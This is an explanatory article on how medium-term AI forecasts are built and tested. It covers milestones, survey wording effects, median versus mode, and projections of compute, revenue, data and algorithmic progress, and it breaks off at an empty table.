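# Forecasting AI progress over the next several years: how a central expectation is built, what it depends on, and how it is tested

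## What a mainline forecast of AI is

A mainline forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a forecaster's central expectation of how the technology will develop, given as a scenario, a set of dates, or both. Most such forecasts cover the medium term, roughly two to ten years ahead, when present trends are still useful evidence but current products are no longer a sufficient guide. A careful forecaster also assigns probabilities to faster and slower progress, so the mainline is somewhere in the middle of a wide range of outcomes and may well be wrong in its details.

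The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI, issued a mainline forecast in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can take over all of a company's AI research to arrive during 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

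Two such sentences rest on many separate claims, or *component predictions*, such as that training compute (the computing power used to train a model) keeps growing at its present rate. Many of these could be somewhat wrong without much effect on the conclusion. A *load-bearing assumption* is a component prediction that substantially changes the conclusion when it is varied within its plausible range. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gave a clear example in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He had assumed that the length of coding task an AI can handle grows *superexponentially*, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. When he assumed ordinary exponential growth instead, with a constant doubling time, and left his other numbers unchanged, his forecast for the full automation of coding became five years later, 2034.

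A forecast date can also be either a median or a mode, and readers often confuse the two. The *median* is as likely to be too early as too late, while the *mode* is the most likely date. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and 35% later or never. The mode is 2027. The cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. Forecasts of AI milestones are usually lopsided in this way, because a milestone can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today.

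Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set most of the detailed story in *AI 2027* in the year they then thought most likely (their mode). Their medians were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland objected that the Guardian and other newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change of view look larger than it was.

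### The chain of argument

Most recent mainline forecasts run through the same five links.

1. Inputs raise capabilities. Companies spend more on compute and staff, and their models improve. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and *scaling laws*, which are regularities measured across many models, tie each doubling of compute or data to a steady fractional gain in performance.
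2. Capabilities automate AI research. Coding goes first. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results, follows.
3. Automation speeds progress. Better tools and more labor let a laboratory try more ideas, up to the limit set by its *experiment compute*, the computing power it can spare for testing them.
4. Faster progress yields general ability. Systems that began as good programmers come to match experts in nearly all mental work.
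5. General ability changes the economy, through products, jobs and eventually output.

The chain forms a feedback loop, since faster progress produces models that automate still more research. Much about *takeoff*, the period from the automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability, depends on how strong that loop is.

Forecasters disagree at three points along it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and RAND staff checked, calls these points *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would reduce the disagreement between forecasters.

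The first step in the forecast that could fail is the one from inputs to capabilities. Optimists about scaling point out that the scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no size at which the laws should fail. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of neural networks, argues that models which work by predicting text lack an inner model of the world and cannot plan, so human-level AI needs a different design. Some skeptics go further and doubt that present systems could invent that design. If they are right, the feedback loop also fails, and every later date in the forecast shifts.

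Other forecasters agree that AI will do a good deal of AI research but disagree about how much this will speed up progress. Some expect a feedback loop that compresses years of work into months. Others expect strong but continuous acceleration that outsiders can see at each stage. Still others think that shortages of hardware, data or new ideas could leave a decade or more between fully automated research and vastly superhuman AI. Forecasters who expect automated research by the same date can therefore have very different expectations for the 2030s.

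The last gap is between what AI can do and its effect on the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread the way earlier general-purpose technologies did. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sign-ups are weak evidence of deep changes in how firms work, but software spreads without anyone rebuilding a factory, so neither precedent is conclusive. Sarma and colleagues note that someone who expects general ability in 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

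### Milestones and measures

People usually describe AI progress as heading toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds. The term is too vague for forecasters to predict when AGI will arrive, so they have replaced it with narrower milestones and with quantities they can track in the meantime.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
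| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Every programmer resigns, and the code for the next model still gets written on time |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can do all of a company's AI research as well as the best human researchers, making them unnecessary | The AI picks next month's experiments, runs them and interprets the results as well as the best scientist in the field |
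| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | One system matches a leading tax lawyer and a leading bridge engineer |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate | With a 50% horizon of five hours, an AI finishes half the tasks that take a skilled person five hours |
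| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms | Four times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient make twelve times the effective compute |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks | The AI Futures Project took 161 as the frontier score in August 2026 |
| Labor uplift | The factor by which AI speeds up the work of researchers or programmers | At 2x, a programmer does in one week what used to take two |
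| Overall acceleration | The factor by which capabilities now rise faster than before | At 2x, six months bring as much improvement as a year used to |

The wording of a milestone matters when comparing forecasts from different dates. The headline milestone of AI 2027 was a "superhuman coder". The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* describes this as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. AC drops most of the speed and cost requirements, so it should arrive somewhat earlier. TED-AI has a more concrete test in the project's model, which is whether the system could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

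Effective compute and ECI measure the same progress in different units. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. It put the index's rise at 15 points a year. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as in the table's invented example, that would be about 1.08 tenfold increases a year, each adding about 14 points. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, called AECI.

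Labor uplift and overall acceleration are easier to mix up, and the difference is large. If a research project takes 30 days, with ten spent writing code and twenty waiting for experiments to run, doubling the speed of coding with AI shortens it to 25 days. The labor uplift in coding is 2x, but the project accelerates by only 1.2x because the chips run the experiments no faster than before. A modest-looking acceleration therefore implies a great deal of automation. Lifland and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and they stressed that this is a much larger effect than making its employees 1.7 times as productive.

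### History: forecasts from 1988 to 2025

The oldest quantitative forecasts used only a very simple form of the first link. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 he expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999 and arrived at 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

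In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable in power to a human brain, whereas earlier forecasts had focused on the computation needed to run one. She used several biological yardsticks, including the computation a person's brain performs over a lifetime and the computation in all of natural selection. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation. Her projection counted expected improvements in algorithms as extra hardware, which introduced effective compute to these forecasts. Her median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, and two years later she moved it up to about 2040.

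The target is the weak point, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. How far an error in the target shifts the forecast depends on how fast computing power grows. An error of a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, which took twenty years when computing power doubled every two years. At twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, the same error shifts the forecast by less than three years. The *AI Futures Model* post judges that the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg hold up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. This supports their choice to track compute more than it supports their use of the brain to estimate how much compute is needed.

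Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a model of the intermediate steps in 2023. It splits AI research into many tasks, lets AI take them over gradually, and feeds the resulting speedup back into AI progress. With his original settings, it forecast AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with updated data the model forecasts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

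Forecasters developed written scenarios alongside the models. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an account of the next five years that he later said rested almost entirely on intuition. It anticipated training runs costing $100 million and export controls on AI chips, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected the controls in mid-2024 and the United States imposed them in late 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) cited growth in compute and improvement in algorithms, and argued that if both continued, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2030.

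AI 2027, published in April 2025, combined the two traditions. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Supplements gave the numbers behind the story. AI Futures Project staff based the compute supplement on chip production and the timelines supplement on measured time horizons, which by then were a more direct guide than comparisons with the brain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team chose a full narrative because plenty of people said that some sort of AI takeover could happen, but few had worked through what it would look like. The story continues well past April 2027, but the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes that month as the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, because after it governments would start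 to consider extreme moves.

### Who makes these forecasts now

The AI Futures Project still covers more of the chain than most. It publishes a model whose settings readers can change, adds each author's personal adjustments, and aims to revise the result every quarter.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplies much of the evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called METR's time horizon series the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. More recently, METR has estimated how fast Anthropic is progressing compared with its historical rate. Epoch AI tracks training compute and benchmark scores, and also builds models. One of them estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, without reference to the brain. In March 2026, its median date for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2033.

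Two groups collect other people's judgments. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The same researchers put the full automation of all occupations at 2116, which is hard to reconcile with 2047 and suggests that many had not thought the question through. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly to track who changes their mind and when. Its median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

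AI companies publish forecasts too, and outsiders test them. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, made that prediction specific enough to test, set out what would have to happen along the way, and gave it a probability of about 6%. Redwood has also had to correct its own expectations. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports time horizons about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, where the author had expected a factor of four. Critics also found errors in the AI 2027 timelines model, and correcting them was part of the reason Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025.

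These forecasters read and rely on one another's work. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's move to 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Redwood's post on Anthropic. When several of them arrive at similar dates, their agreement should count for less than if they had worked from separate evidence.

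## Choosing the question: which milestone, by when, on what conditions

Two forecasts can be compared only if they answer the same question. Before calculating anything, forecasters pick a milestone, decide whether to ask for a date or a probability, and state what they assume about the rest of the world. Any of these choices can move the answer by years, and in one well-documented case a change of wording moved it by decades.

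### The milestone

The case comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, the survey team contacted researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. 2,778 people responded, 15% of those the team reached. To keep the survey short, the team showed each person only some of the questions.

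In one question, 1,714 people forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, 774 people forecast "full automation of labor", meaning the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions excluded advantages that come simply from being human, as in jury service, and respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The even-odds dates already mentioned, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, come from these two questions.

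Since occupations consist largely of tasks, a consistent forecaster should give nearly the same date for both. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or included the time needed for adoption despite the instructions. Until someone separates these explanations, neither date alone can be taken as the view of AI researchers.

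Surveys can use the same name for different milestones. In their survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked about high-level machine intelligence, but they meant machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than beating people at everything. Sarma and colleagues at one point confuse the two definitions, attaching the older one to the 2023 survey's dates.

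A forecaster also has to specify which stage of a capability's arrival the milestone marks. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is used in widely available products; and when it measurably affects society. The Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones belong to the first stage, so a company could reach either one before outsiders notice. The right stage depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. Someone responsible for security needs to know when a dangerous capability exists, while someone planning job training can wait for changes in the labor market.

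### A date or a probability

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues tested whether the form of the question affected the forecasts. They gave a random half of the respondents fixed dates and asked how likely the milestone was by each one. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the dates. For machines that beat people at every task, the forecast reached 50% after 34 years (about 2057) in the fixed-date group and after 17 years (about 2040) in the fixed-probability group. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

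Because the assignment was random, the form of the question probably caused this 17-year gap. The gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Fixed dates had also produced later forecasts in previous AI Impacts surveys, but they can produce earlier ones. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. AI researchers given fixed dates gave an average chance of 30% by 2030, compared with 15% among those given fixed probabilities. Both groups were close to 50% for 2050, and by 2060 the fixed-date group was lower, at 54% compared with 60%. People asked for a probability may drift toward the middle of the scale, which would raise their estimates for early dates and lower them for later ones.

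No standard correction will work if the direction of the effect varies. A forecaster can at least answer both forms of the question and compare the answers. Someone who names 2030 as the even-odds year, but puts only a 35% chance on arrival by the end of 2030, has given two different forecasts and needs to reconcile them.

A survey's forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average crossed 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's answer. For the 2023 survey, this gave 2047 for the tasks question and 2116 for the occupations question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the same data, pooling the two questions and reporting the median expert instead. It finds that the median expert gives full automation a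 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

These dates are no longer the newest, and some milestones have already arrived earlier than respondents expected. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in the title. The 2023 survey is still useful for its evidence on how a question's wording affects the answers.

### The conditions

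Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Any difference between forecasts made before and after August may therefore be partly due to the change in the question rather than a change of opinion.

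The project gives government intervention to slow AI as an example of what the condition excludes. Read literally, the condition also excludes a pause agreed among companies and a war that cuts off the supply of chips. It doesn't exclude ordinary limits on hardware and staff, because the project forecasts those with its model. A collapse in investment is harder to classify, since the obstacle would be financial rather than technical.

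There is a good case for forecasting this way. A government that is considering regulation needs to know what would happen without it, and technical forecasters have no special skill at predicting politics. But readers who want to know when something will actually happen have to add the politics themselves. For any date, the calculation is:

chance of no slowdown × chance of the milestone without one + chance of a slowdown × chance of the milestone with one

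Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a serious slowdown and makes the following estimates. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of the milestone by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no slowdown | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| With a slowdown | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Unconditional | 24% | 48% | 58% | 68% |

For 2028, the calculation is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The median moves only slightly, from the second half of 2028 to early 2029. But the chance that the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030 rises from 20% to 32%, which matters more to anyone planning for a late arrival.

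This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. In practice, rapid progress may alarm governments into acting. For example, if 60 of 100 possible futures would reach the milestone by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, and any slowdown would delay it past that date, the result depends on where the slowdowns occur. If 30 slowdowns are spread evenly across the 100 futures, 18 occur among those 60, leaving 42 that reach the milestone in time. If 27 of the 30 occur among those 60, only 33 are left. The overall chance of a slowdown is 30% in both cases, but the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 falls from 42% to 33%.

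Conditions can also isolate one step in a forecast. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten *superforecasters*, generalists with strong forecasting records, about several hypothetical scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives their answers on whether AI could soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects.

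A superforecaster who gave both the 8% and the 18% forecasts could give AI at most a 44% chance of outperforming researchers on such projects, because 8 ÷ 18 is about 0.44. This is only a rough check, since medians from small groups need not be consistent with each other. Still, the rise from 8% to 18% suggests that superforecasters would remain doubtful to a large degree even if AI became very good at research. Better measurements of AI's research ability would settle only part of their disagreement with people who expect rapid acceleration.

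### Median or mode

The most likely date in an AI forecast (the mode) usually falls before the median, partly because an error in the growth rate multiplies the waiting time. Suppose a milestone is six doublings away and the best guess is six months per doubling, for a wait of three years. If each doubling takes half as long, the milestone arrives 18 months early, but if each takes twice as long, it arrives three years late. Errors of the same proportion therefore stretch the forecast further on the late side.

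A common way to represent this is a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that curve, then:

- mode = median × e^(−σ²)
- mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

With a median wait of four years and σ = 0.8, the mode is 2.1 years and the mean is 5.5. Counting from December 2026, the same forecast therefore has a most likely date around January 2029, a median of December 2030 and a mean in mid-2032.

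If the forecaster becomes more certain and σ falls to 0.4, the mode moves to spring 2030 but the median stays the same. Anyone who tracked only the mode would see a delay of more than a year and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had become more skeptical about AI.

The mode suits a written scenario, which has to follow one path. The median is better for comparing forecasters, and someone preparing for danger should also ask for the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2027 for machines that beat people at every task, and the median was 2047.

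Averages of dates are the least useful, because a few very late answers can dominate them. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey could choose any year up to 5000. When they gave the year by which the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The skew here is across people's answers, while in the lognormal example it is within one person's forecast. In both cases, the late tail makes the mean later than the median.

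### Can anyone tell when it has happened?

The Automated Coder milestone is defined by what matters, whether AI coding is worth more to a company than all of its human programmers. But a company is unlikely to have to choose between the two, and the people best placed to judge are its managers, who may have commercial reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. Two well-informed observers could easily disagree about whether the milestone had been reached.

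AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) included a question about what the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be by December 31, 2025. The benchmark has 500 software problems, taken from real projects and checked by human annotators. Anyone could compare the forecasts with the published scores once the year was over. The drawback is that an AI could solve nearly all 500 problems and still be unable to replace a team of programmers.

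A revenue figure covers a wider range of work than a benchmark, since customers pay for whatever they find useful, and a company can publish it. The question has to specify the company, the source and the accounting, because "annualized" revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, can be far above what a fast-growing company earned over the past year. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, so it is only indirect evidence of what the AI can do.

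Forecasting platforms need criteria that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the meaning of AGI and probably makes the forecasts earlier, because a narrower target is easier to reach. In early 2026 the median forecast on one such platform, Metaculus, was about 2033. The difference between that date and the survey's 2047 therefore comes partly from the question and partly from more than two years of additional evidence.

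Making a question resolvable can also change its meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted its expert panel to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. No objective test could decide between them, so the institute asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. It then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized this step. An expert could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 25% for the rapid scenario, because they expect a quarter of the panel to choose it. The institute later corrected the wording of its report.

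### A checklist for someone else's forecast

- What exactly has to happen? Look up the original definition, and check for words such as "every", "most" and "typical".
- Does the date refer to a capability inside a company, a product in wide use, or an effect on society?
- Did the forecaster supply a date or a probability, and would the other form give a consistent answer?
- What does the forecast assume about regulation, pauses, war and investment? How likely are those assumptions to hold?
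- Is the headline date a mode, a median or a mean? What are the dates for 10% and 90%?
- If the forecast comes from a group, how many people answered this particular question, and how did someone combine their answers?
- Who could establish that the milestone had arrived, and from what evidence?

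## Projecting compute, money, staff and data

Inputs are easier to project than capabilities. Companies order chips and lease data centers well before they use them, so a forecaster can see part of the next two years' growth in advance. Compute also accounts for much of the progress so far. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical analysis of benchmark scores, found that the top models' training compute had risen nearly 5,000-fold, far more than their estimated gains from better algorithms. Anyone who extends a capability trend therefore assumes that the inputs behind it will keep growing.

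Differences in the growth rate compound quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute keeps growing 5× a year, the largest models of 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much as today's. Five years of growth at 2.5× a year would give only about 100 times as much.

### Current growth rates

The figures below come from Epoch AI. The first two are from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, and the next two are from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compiles the revenue data.

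| Input | Growth | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5× a year since 2020 | Estimated compute of the top five models over time |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023 | Chip sales, from financial reports and company disclosures |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 3× a year in 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI's own figures |
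| OpenAI's total compute | About 4× a year in 2024 and 2025 | Power capacity, converted using chip specifications |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 4.7× in 2025, then from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026 | Disclosures and press reports, annualized |

Researchers estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running for two months at 30% of peak speed perform about 10²⁴ operations. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the 5× trend is better established for the first half of the decade than for 2026.

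Epoch estimated OpenAI's total compute from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Using assumptions about which chips OpenAI had, Epoch converted these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill by plausible rental prices gives a similar estimate for 2025.

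Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more money. The cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5× a year, and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so training compute grows about 5.2× a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that total compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

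The revenue total mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the sale while Anthropic counts the full price.

### Why growth may slow

Training compute is growing 5× a year, but the capacity of new chips is growing only 2.5×. Companies have closed the gap partly by training for longer and by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and both have limits.

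Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and that runs should not exceed about nine months, because a company with a deadline would get more useful compute by starting later with better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach that limit around 2027. In a simple version of the argument, a run of *L* years uses the technology available when it starts, and that technology improves at a continuous rate *g*. The useful compute by the deadline is then proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. If chips and methods together improve 3.8× a year, *g* is 1.33 and the best length is nine months. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch's Sevilla and Edelman discussed what happens when runs stop lengthening, and Edelman estimated the remaining growth at 2.5–3× a year.

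Leading AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world total for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4× growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of the world's current output.

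Factories and power plants also take longer to build as orders grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that it takes half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data center, two to three for a very large one or its power plant, and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

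So far, the leading companies have avoided that slowdown. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2× a year when Epoch AI made the estimate in 2025, and the growth rate has since risen to 3× a year. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch. But a few companies can grow quickly by outbidding everyone else, so their growth is weak evidence that total supply can keep pace.

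Several parts of that supply could run short:

- **Memory and packaging.** AI processors need stacks of fast memory, and a factory has to package the two together. Memory made up 63% of AI chip component costs in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.
- **Grid connections.** AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. Land is easy to find, but a site with a large power connection and permits is scarce.
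- **Staff.** OpenAI's headcount has grown about 1.6× a year, much more slowly than its compute. Too few researchers would not reduce the number of chips, but it could limit how well a company uses them.
- **Data.** In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, growing by only 50% by 2030. Images, audio and video might triple the supply. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will run out at about the same time as the money.

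Investors may lose patience before any of these parts run out. In June 2026, Epoch projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to draw down savings or raise outside money to keep expanding.

### What could keep it going

Customers are now paying for much of the compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, while its third-quarter compute spending ran at about $40 billion a year. Better models bring in revenue, which buys compute for the next models. You and Bye caution that growth may be slowing during 2026. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took around four months to double again.

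Long-term contracts let companies build before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic signed a five-year lease for the chips, and lenders committed $34.5 billion against the lease payments. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the portion without a guarantee, which is also repaid last. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit. The deal is good evidence that AI companies can finance tens of billions of dollars of compute, but weaker evidence that they can finance the trillions that the 2030 calculation requires. A fall in demand for AI would also hurt Broadcom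 at the same time as the borrowers whose debt it guarantees.

Companies can also get more from the chips they have. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×, so serving each customer takes fewer chips. A company can also move chips from experiments to training, although this may slow the search for better algorithms. Beren Millidge notes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that two data-labeling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies. The data these companies buy can replace some of the missing web text, but it's unclear how much.

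### How large are the algorithmic gains?

Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers usually measure this either by choosing a performance level and plotting how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, or by fitting an equation that relates performance to compute and release date across many models.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× for training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6× when model size and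 the amount of data stay fixed.

Part of the problem is that researchers have few models to compare. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that single comparison over twelve months gives an absurd result, that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's measures how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one, and much of that reduction can come from *distillation*, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does little to create abilities that no model has yet, so a forecaster of new milestones should use a lower figure than 60×.

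A more basic objection is that many gains appear only at large scale. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference to efficiency, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

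They then compared *transformers*, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these curves to the compute of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360×. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

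If this is right, what looked like a stream of new discoveries was largely the growing benefit of a few old ones as compute increased. Measured algorithmic progress would then slow if compute growth slowed. However, the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusion extrapolates from them to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that, alternatively, researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more compute. With less compute, they might look for different ones. Epoch AI also points out that models improved during the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

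### How far a slowdown moves a milestone

Suppose a milestone is three years away on current trends, and capability depends only on effective compute. Training compute grows 5× a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, and algorithms improve 3× a year, or 0.48. Effective compute therefore grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so the milestone needs about 3.5 orders of magnitude more than today.

If the growth of compute halves to 0.35 tenfold increases a year, or about 2.2×, and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, their combined growth is 0.83 tenfold increases a year and the wait is 4.3 years, a delay of 15 months. If algorithmic progress halves too, the wait is six years, twice the original.

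| Algorithmic gain per year | Delay if it continues | Delay if it halves too |
|---|---|---|
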